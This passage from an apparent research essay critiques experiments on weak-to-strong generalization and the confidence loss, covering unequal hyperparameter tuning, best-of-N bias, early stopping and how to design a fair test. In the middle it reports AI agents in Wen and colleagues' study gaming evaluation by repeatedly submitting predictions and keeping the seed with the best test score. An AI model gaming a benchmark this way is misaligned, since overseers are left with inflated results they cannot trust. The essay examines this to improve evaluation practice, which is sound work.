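On ImageNet, two groups trained the same ViT-B/8 student on labels from AlexNet. Burns and colleagues used a fixed learning rate and five epochs, and their naive student scored 64.2%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* searched over learning rates and training lengths, and its naive student scored 66.8%, despite a slightly less accurate supervisor. That 2.6-point gap is nearly twice the 1.4 points that the confidence loss then added. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, but a tuned student with the confidence loss could easily beat an untuned baseline even if the loss itself did not help.

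When training stops also matters. In the original language experiments, early stopping based on the weak labels saved roughly 5 of the 15 points of median PGR that students otherwise lost after their peak. Researchers who used early stopping only with the confidence loss would mistakenly attribute that gain to the loss.

Trying several settings for only one method and reporting the best creates a similar bias, as in Xu and colleagues' best-of-six results. If the loss had no effect, single runs had a standard deviation of one point and each setting's score averaged three runs, the best of six would appear to gain about 0.7 points, slightly more than their average gain on HH-RLHF. The bias would be smaller if the six settings tended to do well or badly together.

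Liu and colleagues tried four values of alpha, from 0.2 to 0.8, before comparing the confidence loss with their own method on the waterbird photos. This is fairer to the loss than using a single default value. A fair comparison with naive finetuning would need tuning the baseline equally, for example by trying four learning rates.

Selection can also happen through seeds alone. Wen and colleagues let AI agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation of models. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the best of 16 seeds scores about 1.8 points above average. That adds 0.09 to PGR when the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling is 20 points, and 0.9 when the gap is 2 points.

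Only very strict limits on submissions, around ten over hundreds of hours, stopped such tricks. Wen and colleagues recommend testing new methods on entirely separate datasets. They did this with two methods that the agents had found on chat preferences. One also worked on maths and coding, while the other failed on coding. The confidence loss wasn't among the earlier methods they tuned for comparison, so the project doesn't show how well it would work under these conditions.

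### A fair test

A fair test would choose alpha, the warm-up and the threshold rule on a few development datasets with true labels, then fix them before training on any of the test datasets. Choosing alpha by accuracy on weak labels wouldn't work well because it favours the student that imitates its supervisor most closely. The naive baseline should get the same number of runs to tune its learning rate, training length and stopping rule, and its predictions should also be scored with the balanced cutoff.

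Researchers should train both students on the same weak labels for each seed, then publish the accuracy of the supervisor, both students and the ceiling for every dataset and seed. Readers could then calculate PGR and see whether a change in the median came from broad improvement or from a few datasets with narrow gaps between supervisor and ceiling.

On a limited budget, running more datasets is usually better than running more seeds for learning whether the loss helps on a typical dataset. Suppose the loss's true effect has a standard deviation of two points across datasets, which is roughly what Lang and colleagues' results suggest, and single runs on the same dataset have a standard deviation of one point. With 22 datasets, the average effect has a standard error of 0.52 points with one seed per dataset, 0.46 with three and 0.43 with 17. With 44 datasets and one seed each, the standard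 error is 0.37.

It still takes many seeds to show that the loss helps or hurts on a single dataset. People supervising a superhuman model would need to know whether it helps or hurts on their own task, but they would have no true labels to check against. EleutherAI argues that they would need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision.
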